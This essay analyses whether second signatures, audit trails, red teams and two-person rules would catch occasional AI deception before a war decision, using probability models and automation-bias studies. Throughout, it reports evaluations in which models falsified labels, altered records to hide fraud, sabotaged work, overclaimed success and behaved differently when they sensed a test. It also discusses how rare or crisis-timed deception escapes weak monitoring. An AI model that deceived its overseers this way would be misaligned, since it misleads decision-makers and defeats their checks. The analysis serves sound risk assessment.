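# Would Institutional Checks Stop Inconsistent AI Deception Before a Catastrophic Decision?

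## What inconsistent AI deception is and how it could reach a human decision

AI deception occurs when an AI system produces output that misleads the people who rely on it. Research on it mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many organisations now also run these models as agents, which search files, write software or compile reports over many steps with little supervision. Much of the literature is about models that lie consistently to achieve a hidden aim. But a model could also mislead people only occasionally, with no lasting aim, and one of those occasions could be when a head of government is deciding whether to go to war. Governments and armed forces already have checks against bad information, such as second signatures, rival sources and people whose job is to object. The question is whether those checks would expose the falsehood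 before anyone acted on it.

### Deception, error and scheming

An AI system deceives when it has the true answer available but creates a false belief, either by stating something false or by leaving something out. It makes an ordinary error when it gives a false output because it lacks the information or ability to give a true one.

Nobody can directly observe whether a system "had the true answer available", so researchers infer it by reading the reasoning text that many models write before they answer, or by changing one detail of the task and seeing whether the true answer appears. Reasoning text is weak evidence on its own because it may not match the process that produced the answer.

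*Scheming* is the covert pursuit by an AI of a goal that its developers or users did not intend. *Inconsistent deception* is misleading output that an AI produces in some contexts or runs and not in others, without pursuing one goal across them. (A run is one pass through a task from the start. Two runs of the same task can differ because a language model normally picks its words partly at random.)

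How much harm a deceptive output can do depends on which decisions people base on it. A *critical decision* is a human decision that could by itself start a catastrophe, such as ordering a pre-emptive strike. A *routine output* is an AI output that no critical decision is based on. A *catch* occurs when the people running a check identify a deceptive output as false before anyone acts on it. It is a *heeded catch* if the institution then changes how much it relies on the AI.

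### How often models deceive

The clearest case of a single model behaving in opposite ways is a simulated fraud. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) put AI agents into fictional workplaces and searched for situations in which they would misbehave. In one scenario, a founder who is winding up his company wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. In 13 of 20 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 altered company records in ways that could hide evidence against him. In a related run, it refused to send investors his misleading figure. In another, it sent the figure, then found stronger evidence, gave its findings to the lawyer and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. It is hard to name one goal that all of these runs serve.

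A cleaner experiment by the same team changed only the consequence stated in the prompt. The researchers gave a model transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instruction, and asked it to label each one compliant or non-compliant. The right label was always non-compliant. When the prompt said that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to train future models not to behave this way, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the prompt said this about transcripts labelled compliant instead, the rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. In some calls, the model acknowledged the refusal in its reasoning just before giving the false label.

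That is deception on any reasonable test, but it is less clearly *inconsistent* deception. Although the labels flip with the context, one fairly steady preference for keeping the refusals would explain most of the flips, so erratic output can come from a steady preference.

Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, so these percentages don't estimate how often models deceive in ordinary work. The wording of the task also matters a great deal. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to label at all. Results also differ between models. In a scenario where an agent had objected to an experiment, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did something covert in one of 20, and ten other models did nothing covert in a combined 200 runs.

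Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated research task, involving data labelling, run by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It falsified none in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would do. Apollo gives this apparent improvement little weight because the testers had only three days and, at the highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of Astra's samples contained remarks about being tested. The model may therefore behave differently when it sees no sign of a test. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that context also affected an older model, GPT-5, from 2025,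 which acted deceptively in 3% of runs with a weakly worded goal and 21% with a strongly worded one.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its own use of Codex, its coding agent, with simulated tools, and had a monitoring model grade the final turn for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged Astra at level 3 or above in 0.063% of tasks and Sol in 0.135%. Those flags cover every kind of misbehaviour, and OpenAI's examples involve exceeding permissions rather than lying. Flags at level 1 or 2 were far more common, at 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. Overstated confidence and overclaimed success mostly belong in this milder range. That ranking makes sense for a coding tool, but in a report on whether a neighbouring country is about to attack, overstated confidence alone could be enough to cause a catastrophic decision.

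Later models have not improved in every respect. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Anthropic reports that it found no long-horizon strategic deception when monitoring its model Claude Mythos 5.1, but that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false.

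Tests of whether a model summarises honestly come closest to the work of compiling an assessment. Digital Applied (2026), a commercial blog that reviewed Anthropic's June 2026 card, reports that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest code summaries 4.6% of the time, against 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models from different developers differ about as widely on reward hacking, a behaviour related to deception in which a model games the score instead of doing the task. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg reports in *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* that the security firm Gray Swan measured rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

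Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected about 3.4 million X posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that matched search terms for AI trouble and included an image or a link to a chat. One language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, and a stronger one gave each of the remaining 183,420 a score out of nine for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents that scored five or more. The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319, while the number of posts on the subject grew only 1.7 times.

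The model that scored the incidents was instructed to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, which makes the count more credible than a simple collection of complaints would be. But 516 of the 698 incidents received the lowest qualifying score, and the total includes disobedience that was not covert. The count also can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many conversations had no incident, and wider use of agents could explain part of the rise.

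None of these figures comes from a system that writes intelligence assessments, but they make it reasonable to expect that a current model will sometimes misreport its own work, and that small changes in the task will greatly change how often it does so.

### The "Hot Mess" measure

A separate line of research asks whether AI failures in general are erratic or goal-directed. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same question to a model at least 30 times in most of their experiments and split its error into two parts:

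$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the scatter of the single answers around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

$$\text{Incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

A model that picks the same wrong option every time scores 0. A model whose answers scatter around the right one scores 1.

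The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from mid-2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Even on the same question, answers with longer-than-median reasoning varied more than those with shorter reasoning, at about the same accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, coherence stayed level or fell with size, though that trend is noisy. Hägele and colleagues take the results as some evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained the model to pursue.

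The measure cannot show that AI deception must be erratic too. An online critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that "incoherent" ordinarily means muddled or self-defeating, while the technical term is only a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly "incoherent" even though it is almost never wrong. The critique adds that a small model failing from lack of ability also shows up as biased, though it pursues no bad goal, and that the paper more or less excludes deceptive schemers by assumption. A reply that appears to come from the paper's team conceded that the term had confused readers and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The paper now uses "error-incoherence". Hägele and colleagues note that the method needs a known right answer, which limits what it can show about hidden objectives.

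The objection is even stronger for deception. Suppose a model lies on a yes-or-no output with probability *p* in each run, and the output is scored by squared error. The error is then *p*, the squared bias is *p*², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is 1 − *p*. A model that lies in 0.17% of runs scores 0.998, and one that lies in 85.6% of runs scores 0.144. Because the score depends only on how often the model lies, a schemer that lied rarely to avoid notice would score the same as a model that lied at random at the same rate. The paper therefore gives some reason to expect scattered mistakes in long tasks, such as compiling an intelligence assessment, but it leaves open whether the deceptive outputs among those mistakes follow a pattern.

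### A false warning in five steps

Suppose a government uses an AI system to compile a nightly assessment of a hostile neighbour. The neighbour is holding a large exercise and has moved missile units out of their bases. One night the system's connection to the satellite archive fails. The system usually notes such gaps, but this time it writes that satellite images confirm crews loading warheads, and that an attack within 48 hours is very likely. It has claimed to have finished a check it never made, much as a coding agent might overclaim success, and it has no aim of starting a war. The government's advisers read the warning and recommend striking first.

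The claim passes through five steps on its way to an order, and a different check sits at each.

1. Raw data. Radar tracks and intercepted messages arrive. They are genuine but ambiguous, because for a while an exercise and a preparation for war look alike. The check is an independent source of intelligence, such as an ally's satellite or a human informant, whose information reaches the government without passing through the AI system.

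2. AI summary. The system boils thousands of items down to two pages, and here the falsehood enters. The check is an audit trail, a record of inputs, outputs and actions from which someone can reconstruct a decision. In this case the record would show that the system never retrieved an image.

3. Analyst's report. An analyst rewrites the summary in the service's usual format, adds a judgement and signs it. From now on the claim about the images carries a human name, and readers further up may not know that a machine wrote it first. The check is a red team, a group with the task of attacking a plan, an assessment or a system to find its weaknesses. It could go after the report now, or it could have gone after the AI system months earlier.

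4. Advice. Military and political advisers meet, treat the report as settled and argue about options. The check is a devil's advocate, a person or office with the job of arguing against the prevailing judgement.

5. Order. The head of government decides, and the order goes down to the people who would carry it out. The check is a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to agree or act together before a step goes ahead.

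One view is that the checks would stop the falsehood before it affected the decision. It has to get past all five, and any one of them is enough to stop it. The falsehood also has no plan behind it and nothing else in the record to support it, and the same system might contradict it the next day. A model that occasionally misleads people would probably have done so in many routine outputs, and the institution would have learnt to distrust it well before a critical decision came up.

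The opposing view is that the institution would accept the warning without properly checking it. The five checks are independent only if they fail for different reasons, and the analyst, the advisers and the second officer may all be relying on the same AI summary. They have perhaps 48 hours. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of searching for information oneself, makes each of them less likely to go back to the raw data. If the earlier false reports did no harm, the staff may also have learnt to tolerate them.

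## How often an AI must deceive, and how often it must be caught

An institution can learn to distrust a deceptive AI system only if someone catches a falsehood before a critical decision rests on one. Whether that happens depends on how often the system deceives, how often checkers catch it, and how many deceptive outputs it takes to produce a disastrous decision. If it takes hundreds, a system that deceives inconsistently is close to harmless, because staff would almost certainly expose it first. If one is enough, much depends on whether it comes before staff have caught an earlier deception.

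### Anthropic's argument about governments

Anthropic has published the clearest case that an AI would have to deceive many times to cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes eight "pathways" by which a model working inside a powerful organisation could create the conditions for one. The eighth is *decision sabotage* in major governments. A model that officials use very widely could shape the information and ideas that reach their leaders, and so push important decisions towards its own interests. Anthropic thinks governments account for most of the risk outside AI developers.

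Anthropic rates each pathway on frequency, meaning how often the model would have to misbehave, and complexity, meaning how difficult the hardest single act would be. It rates decision sabotage high on frequency and moderate on complexity. To change a key decision, a model would have to choose what to show leaders and their advisers over many interactions without alerting anyone. A model could hardly do this without a fairly steady aim, and Anthropic's tests had found no such aim in Claude Opus 4.6, the report's main subject. The company therefore considers the lack of a consistent propensity a strong safeguard, "largely sufficient to rule out risk".

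The other two safeguards are weaker. Anthropic rates governments' restricted use of AI as moderate protection, reasoning that governments adopt new technology cautiously and that AI models are not publicly known as highly reliable. It rates monitoring as weak because it sees little of what its models do in other organisations. For outside customers in general, its only monitoring for sabotage is voluntary reports from users and researchers. It still expects a government's own staff to have a fairly good chance of noticing sabotage from the model's visible reasoning or clumsy recommendations.

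A plot is harder to hide if it requires frequent deception. If checkers catch each deceptive output independently with probability *d*, the chance that all *m* outputs a plot needs will get through is (1 − *d*)^*m*. When checkers catch 30% of falsehoods, a single one gets through 70% of the time, ten in a row get through 2.8% of the time, and twenty in a row less than 0.1%. Anthropic makes a similar point: a handful of unambiguous attempts, once staff had detected them, could lead it to pull the model from important work, modify it heavily or watch it much more closely.

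### METR's doubts and the August report

This case is only as good as the evidence about the model's propensities, which outside reviewers doubted most. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), staff at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed that the overall risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. They only "mostly" agreed on governments, and they found a significant issue with the reasoning, which is METR's label for a flaw that casts real doubt on a claim but does not overturn the main conclusion.

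METR objected that the government pathway relies on Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of mostly simulated situations designed to reveal bad goals, and that this assessment was not sensitive enough, partly because models can often recognise a test. METR also knew of misbehaviour the assessment had missed. For instance, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one internal set of long software tasks. There was even less evidence specific to governments, which Anthropic describes as a few "very lightweight" assessments.

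One of the review's smaller criticisms is that Anthropic never stated how often a model would have to misbehave before the company concluded that it had a dangerous goal. A model that lies once in a thousand outputs, for no constant reason, has no consistent propensity to lie in the ordinary sense, so it could probably pass an assessment that looks for one. METR also discusses a test of whether a model can deliberately misbehave rarely enough to escape detection in evaluations, but often enough to do so at least once in a large deployment. Anthropic told METR that the model had performed poorly, but it had little confidence in this result because it had not managed to get the model's best effort.

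METR said it would have been less confident overall if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could veto the review's publication, which is a reason to give METR's criticisms somewhat more weight than its agreement.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic explains in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it did so because it was less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

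Anthropic also changed the structure of its argument. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) goes through the August claims one by one. Government decisions are still among the eight pathways, but Anthropic now separates *pervasive* misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs and would probably show up in tests, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. Inconsistent deception mostly belongs in the second group. Anthropic rates the expected harm from unknown, severe context-dependent misalignment as low, but it is less confident in this rating than in its rating for the pervasive kind.

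The company also narrowed its description of the threat. In February, the description included models that "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". The August version leaves out honest mistakes. The invented satellite check in the nightly assessment may have been an honest mistake, so the August version may not cover it.

thezvi accepts that the low rating is probably right for current models but finds the supporting arguments weak. The "context" that sets off bad behaviour could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or a chance to gain a great deal, and in either case context-dependent misalignment might be the more dangerous kind. He is also sceptical of Anthropic's claim that it would catch at least one attempt before any succeeded. Harmful misalignment would have to look different from the minor misbehaviour that developers already see and tolerate.

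His best evidence is that Anthropic failed to notice three incidents in which its models broke into real websites during evaluations that mistakenly gave them internet access. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. In a follow-up letter, US Representative Casar's office put the number of runs in that search at 141,006 and asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no other incidents. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. These were break-ins, not lies, but they show that rare misbehaviour can go unnoticed in a developer's own records.

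### When one false output is enough

Anthropic's frequency rating applies to a model trying to steer a government. Such a model would probably need to produce many deceptive outputs, since officials hear from many people and reversing a policy takes a consistent story. But an inconsistent deceiver isn't steering anything. In the nightly assessment example, the only false output in the chain of events is one invented sentence about warheads.

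Anthropic's list of eight pathways does not include this case. Three of the pathways would require only a few acts, but very skilful ones, such as hiding a flaw in important software for a later model to exploit. Anthropic counts the model's lack of propensity for these acts as only a moderate safeguard. In its discussion of targeted research sabotage, it acknowledges that the model could plausibly make occasional attempts when an unusual context makes it act out of character.

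To put a false sentence in a warning, an AI has to misbehave only rarely and in a simple way. Anthropic reasons that the less often a model must misbehave, and the easier the misbehaviour is, the more the case for safety has to rest on monitoring and other measures specific to the pathway. But for governments, Anthropic rates monitoring as weak.

A good reply is that a single falsehood would lack confirmation, and that many false outputs would make war less likely, for example by playing down a threat. A single falsehood is most dangerous when real signals already point in the same direction, as the missile movements do in the example. It can also seem confirmed if the analyst, the military adviser and the political adviser all repeat it, because the head of government then appears to have three separate sources.

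So *m* is probably large for most false outputs and one for a few. The outcome then depends on whether the institution catches some of the harmless falsehoods before it meets a harmful one.

### A race between the first catch and the first failure

Let *q* be the share of outputs that are deceptive, and *d* the probability that checkers catch a deceptive output. For any one output, the probability that it is deceptive and that someone catches it is *qd*. The chance of no catch in *n* outputs is (1 − *qd*)^*n*, so

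$$P(\text{at least one catch in } n \text{ outputs}) = 1-(1-qd)^n$$

In Apollo Research's data-labelling test, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived 36% of the time and GPT-6 Astra deceived 0.17% of the time. If each model wrote one assessment a night and deceived at those rates, and staff caught 30% of the falsehoods, they would have about a 90% chance of catching Sol at least once within 20 nights. They would need about 4,500 nights, or more than 12 years, to have the same chance of catching Astra.

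That looks like an argument against honest models, but Astra would also take far longer to produce a falsehood at a critical decision. To compare the two delays, suppose that the system produces 100 routine outputs for each output that a critical decision rests on. A *critical failure* is a deceptive output at a critical decision that nobody catches. In each round of 101 outputs, the expected number of catches is 101*qd* and the expected number of critical failures is *q*(1 − *d*). When *q* is small, two such events in one round are very unlikely, so the chance that a catch comes first is roughly its share of the total:

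$$P(\text{catch first}) \approx \frac{101qd}{101qd+q(1-d)} = \frac{101d}{101d+(1-d)}$$

The *q* cancels out. With *d* = 0.3, the result is 30.3/(30.3 + 0.7), or about 98%. A model that deceives ten times less often takes ten times as long to reach either event, and their likely order stays the same. (For large *q* the exact figure is a little higher, because in each round the routine outputs come before the critical one. At *q* = 10% it is 99.7%.)

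Catching a deception does little good if an analyst corrects the sentence and nothing else changes, and organisations often have reasons to treat a catch as a one-off fault. If the institution heeds only one catch in ten, the expected number of heeded catches per round falls to 3.03*q*, and a heeded catch comes first in 3.03/(3.03 + 0.7) of cases, or about 81%.

These odds describe which event comes first, not the chance of a catastrophe in a particular year. Take a government that makes ten critical decisions, with 1,000 routine outputs in between, and a model that deceives in 0.1% of outputs. Counting every catch, heeded or not, a catch comes first in 26% of cases and a critical failure in 0.6%. In the other 73%, neither happens, and staff would have the same clean record as if the model never deceived.

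If the same model deceived ten times as often, a critical failure would come before staff caught the model in 1.9% of histories. That is about three times the risk, rather than ten, because staff would catch the model first in 94% of histories. Catching deception therefore limits the harm from a model that deceives often much more than the harm from one that deceives rarely. The second model is safe mostly because it rarely deceives.

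Testing before deployment has a similar limit. If a test finds no deception, a standard rule of thumb gives the highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence, as three divided by the number of runs. Astra's 20,000 clean runs can therefore rule out only rates above about 0.015%. At that rate, a government that took a million outputs from a model would receive about 150 deceptive ones. Even this limit holds only if the model behaves in use as it does in tests, which Apollo doubted.

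### What the figures assume

The 98% and 81% rest on these assumptions:

1. Every output has the same chance of being deceptive, whatever the stakes, and one deception makes another neither more nor less likely.
2. Checkers catch 30% of deceptive outputs, both routine and critical, and each catch is independent of the others. The 30% covers all the checks together.
3. There are 100 routine outputs for each critical decision.
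4. Every falsehood that gets through at a critical decision starts a catastrophe.
5. For the 98%, the institution heeds every catch. For the 81%, it heeds one in ten. A heeded catch ends the danger for good.
6. The model and the checks stay the same until one of the two events happens.
7. False alarms do not change how checkers or managers behave.

Nobody has measured these quantities in a government, so the useful exercise is to change them one at a time.

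| Change | Any catch comes first | Heeded catch comes first, if one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 98% | 81% |
| 1,000 routine outputs per critical decision | 99.8% | 98% |
| 10 routine outputs per critical decision | 83% | 32% |
| Checkers catch 10% of all falsehoods | 92% | 53% |
| Checkers catch 3% of routine falsehoods and 30% of critical ones | 83% | 32% |
| Checkers catch 30% of routine falsehoods and 90% of critical ones | 99.7% | 97% |
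| One critical falsehood in ten that gets through starts a catastrophe | 99.8% | 98% |
| Deception is 5 times as common at critical decisions | 90% | 47% |
| Deception is 20 times as common at critical decisions | 72% | 20% |
| Deception occurs only at critical decisions | 30% | 4% |

Some of the changes help the institution. Assumption 4 is very pessimistic, since many falsehoods would be irrelevant to the decision or would push it toward restraint. People may also check more carefully when a war is at stake, if they have the time.

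The weak checking of routine outputs is a more serious problem. The argument relies on catching the system while little is at stake, but staff have the least reason to check an output when little depends on it. In February, even Anthropic's automatic monitor for its staff's use of its coding tool was only guaranteed to cover a tenth of most users' prompts. A monitor that checks exactly a tenth of the outputs can't catch more than a tenth of the falsehoods, however good it is. METR recommended raising the coverage to nearly all prompts.

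Several checks in a row would help more if they were independent. Five such checks, each catching 30% of falsehoods, would together catch 83%. If the same AI summary misled all five checkers, they would together catch about 30%.

Assumption 6 is doubtful because developers replace their models every few months, and what staff have learnt about one model's faults may not apply to the next. An institution that switches models often may never collect enough outputs from any one of them to learn much about its faults.

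The figures fall furthest when the AI deceives only at critical decisions. The hundred routine outputs are then all honest, so staff learn nothing from them. Checkers have a 30% chance of catching the first critical falsehood. If only one catch in ten leads the institution to change, the chance that it changes before a critical failure is about 4%.

A schemer might deliberately save its lies for a crisis. An inconsistent deceiver could also lie more in a crisis without planning to, because it would face long documents, missing data and strong pressure to give an answer. That would fit the "Hot Mess" results on long reasoning and Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 under pressure.

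It is hard to judge how much deception rates might differ between routine and critical decisions. Changing the stated consequence of a label made false answers about five times as common for Mythos Preview and more than 20 times as common for Claude Opus 4.8, so the middle rows on deception in the table are not far-fetched. But that experiment did not compare routine work with critical decisions, and Astra's clean runs, in which the prompt explained the harm, suggest that high stakes might make some models more honest. If deception were ten times rarer at critical decisions, a catch that people acted on would come first about 98% of the time. The protective argument therefore depends much more on how deception varies with the stakes than on how common it is overall.

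### Why people miss rare falsehoods

The model above treats *d* as a fixed number, independent of *q*. In human checkers, the two are probably linked. In studies of visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, in a rough imitation of airport X-ray screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one.

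Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these misses were slips by people who had got into the habit of pressing "no". When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of their own mistakes. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) responded with a longer series of experiments, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, and found that the tendency to miss rare targets persisted. They concluded that rarity changes how much evidence people demand rather than how well they can tell a target from a harmless object.

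Experts working on real cases also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

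An effect of this size modestly lowers the chance that a heeded catch comes first. In the 2005 experiment, the share of targets that people found fell from 93% to 70%, or by about a quarter. Cutting *d* by a quarter, from 0.3 to about 0.23, lowers that chance from 81% to 75%. But the rarest targets in the experiment appeared once in a hundred images, and deceptive outputs may be much rarer.

Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analyzed millions of searches from a phone game about airport screening in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*. Players were very bad at finding items that almost never appeared. If extreme rarity pushed *d* down to 0.1, a heeded catch would come before the first critical failure only 53% of the time. So *q* doesn't really cancel. As deception becomes rarer, so do critical failures, but the first one is more likely to happen without an earlier warning.

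It is uncertain how far this carries over to reading. A screener can see a tool in an X-ray image, but a false sentence in an assessment looks like a true one until someone opens the source. If the rarity of false sentences affects analysts, it probably does so earlier, when they decide whether opening the source is worth the effort.

Checkers would have a sensible reason not to bother, because when deception is rare, most of their flags can be false alarms. If 0.1% of outputs are deceptive, and checkers catch 30% of those but wrongly flag 2% of honest outputs, they will raise about 67 false alarms for every real catch. A checker who wants to be right most of the time will flag less, and a manager will give the next alarm less attention after dozens of false ones. Assumption 7 could fail in this way, which would lower both *d* and the share of catches that the institution heeds.

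In their 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people kept to a better standard when targets became rare again if they had first done short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback. An institution could copy this by planting known falsehoods among routine outputs and telling checkers afterwards which ones they had missed. This would also let it measure *d* and how often a catch leads to any change. It would still not know how often the AI deceives when a decision is critical, because the institution would have written the planted falsehoods.

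## Two-person rules and double checks

Another checker raises the catch rate *d* only by looking at the false claim and noticing something the others missed. In the false-warning example, the two-person rule is the check nearest to the order, but the officers who apply it never look at the claim.

### What a launch crew confirms

Armed forces use two-person rules mainly around nuclear weapons. According to the US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), the rule is meant to prevent anyone acting alone from carrying out an incorrect or unauthorised procedure on a weapon. Both people must know the task well enough to notice a wrong step. In missile silos, the equipment also enforces the rule. For example, two launch keys are set too far apart for one person to turn both, according to *Two-man rule*, an entry on The President and the Bomb, a reference site about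 nuclear command.

Other measures, which the US Department of Defense (DoD) calls "use control", protect the order itself. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a DoD safety manual, gives their aim as preventing anyone from launching a weapon "except when directed by competent authority". One such measure is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming a weapon without an authorised code. US Air Force doctrine lists it alongside the two-person rule.

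Before a launch, the crew confirms that the order is authentic and that nobody is acting alone. It has no way to check whether the belief behind the order is true. In the example, the head of government gave the order through the proper channels and the codes match, so two conscientious officers would turn their keys without having read the false sentence about the warheads.

The two-person rule guards against a rogue officer or an accidental action, and together with the codes it would probably also stop an AI system that tried to send a launch order itself. It offers no protection when the person with the authority to give the order has been misled, but that isn't a flaw in the rule.

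A government could bring in the second person earlier, by requiring another minister to agree before a strike or a second analyst to countersign the report. That person would have to judge whether the neighbour is about to attack. The value of this depends on whether two people notice a machine's mistake more often than one does.

### One person or two beside an automated aid

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tested this directly in *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s. She was studying two kinds of mistake that automation bias produces. A *commission error* is following an automated recommendation that other available information contradicts. An analyst makes one by signing the claim about the warheads when a log shows that the system never retrieved an image. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automated aid did not report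 it. The analyst would make one if the system had not reported the broken connection and the analyst had assumed that the satellite coverage was complete.

Skitka recruited 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They completed four simulated flights on a computer, using a joystick to follow a moving target and pressing a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. They also had to respond when a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced these events and recommended what to do. Six times it failed to announce an event, and six times it gave a false directive, for instance by reporting that a gauge was in the red zone when it was normal. The researchers told everyone that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges and the map were always right. Participants could detect a false directive just by looking at another part of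 the screen.

In each pair, the pilot used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka also varied the training. One group was told they could check the aid's directives, and another was told they must. A third group was also told they must, and was taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

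On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six false directives and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Neither a second crew member nor the prompt to verify made a statistically significant difference to either number. Only the training about the bias helped. Participants who received it followed 2.59 false directives, compared with 3.31 for those told only that they must check and 3.84 for those told that they could. The training did not reduce the number of missed events.

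Independent crew members would have done much better. Suppose one person alone follows 54% of false directives, the average of 3.25 out of six. If a second person independently followed the same share, and either could stop the crew by objecting, a pair would follow only 29%, or fewer than two out of six. With 48 pairs and 48 solo participants, a drop that large would very probably have shown up, but a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

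An earlier experiment in the same report shows that the aid caused many of the omissions. Eighty students did the task alone, half of them with the aid. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18 of them. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for the others. An institution in this position would have a good reason to keep using its AI system, even though the system made its staff worse at noticing certain problems.

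The students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six false directives, but this is hard to blame on excessive trust, because they underestimated the aid's accuracy. They thought about 82% of its directives were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task also tended to make more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. So an analyst can doubt an AI system in general and still not check a particular sentence it writes.

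The crew experiment has limits. The participants were students with nothing at stake. Both members of a pair looked at the same display, so the second person brought no new information, and the co-pilot's arithmetic left less attention for the gauges. Two rested analysts with time to read might do better, but they would have a harder job than the students, who had the right answer on the screen. False directives were also fairly common in the solo experiment, at six in 100 events, while an AI system might mislead its users far less often. The prevalence effect suggests people would miss a larger share of such rare falsehoods.

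Skitka reports that automation bias also remained a problem in a parallel study of pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center. All of the pilots worked in pairs, so the study can't show whether a second pilot helped, but it weakens the objection that only students make these mistakes.

### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before one of them gives the dose. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), on the patient-safety site PSNet, summarizes Koyama, Maddox and colleagues' systematic review of this practice. They found 13 studies and considered three of them high-quality. Only one of the three showed fewer errors with double checks.

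In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepts that good studies are scarce but defends independent double checks if hospitals use them judiciously. The reply is fair, because weak evidence of a benefit isn't evidence that there is none. The dispute is partly about what counts as a double check.

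Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 medications to children in hospital and reported the results in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Nurses nearly always made the second check when the rules required it, but they rarely made it independently. Usually the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse had already shared information that could influence the second. Primed checks did not make errors any rarer or less severe than a check by one nurse did. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, according to IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors*, which reprints the study's conclusions.

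If a second analyst reads the AI's summary or hears the first analyst's conclusion before examining the evidence, her check is primed. Her signature would look the same as if she had worked it out for herself.

One result from the hospital study is more encouraging. Errors were less common and less serious when nurses made a second check that the rules did not require, according to pslhub's summary, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). These nurses may have already suspected that something was wrong with the dose, or they may have been more careful to begin with, and an observational study can't separate these explanations. But if suspicion was the reason, a second opinion may be worth more when someone asks for it because of a specific doubt than when everyone gets one automatically.

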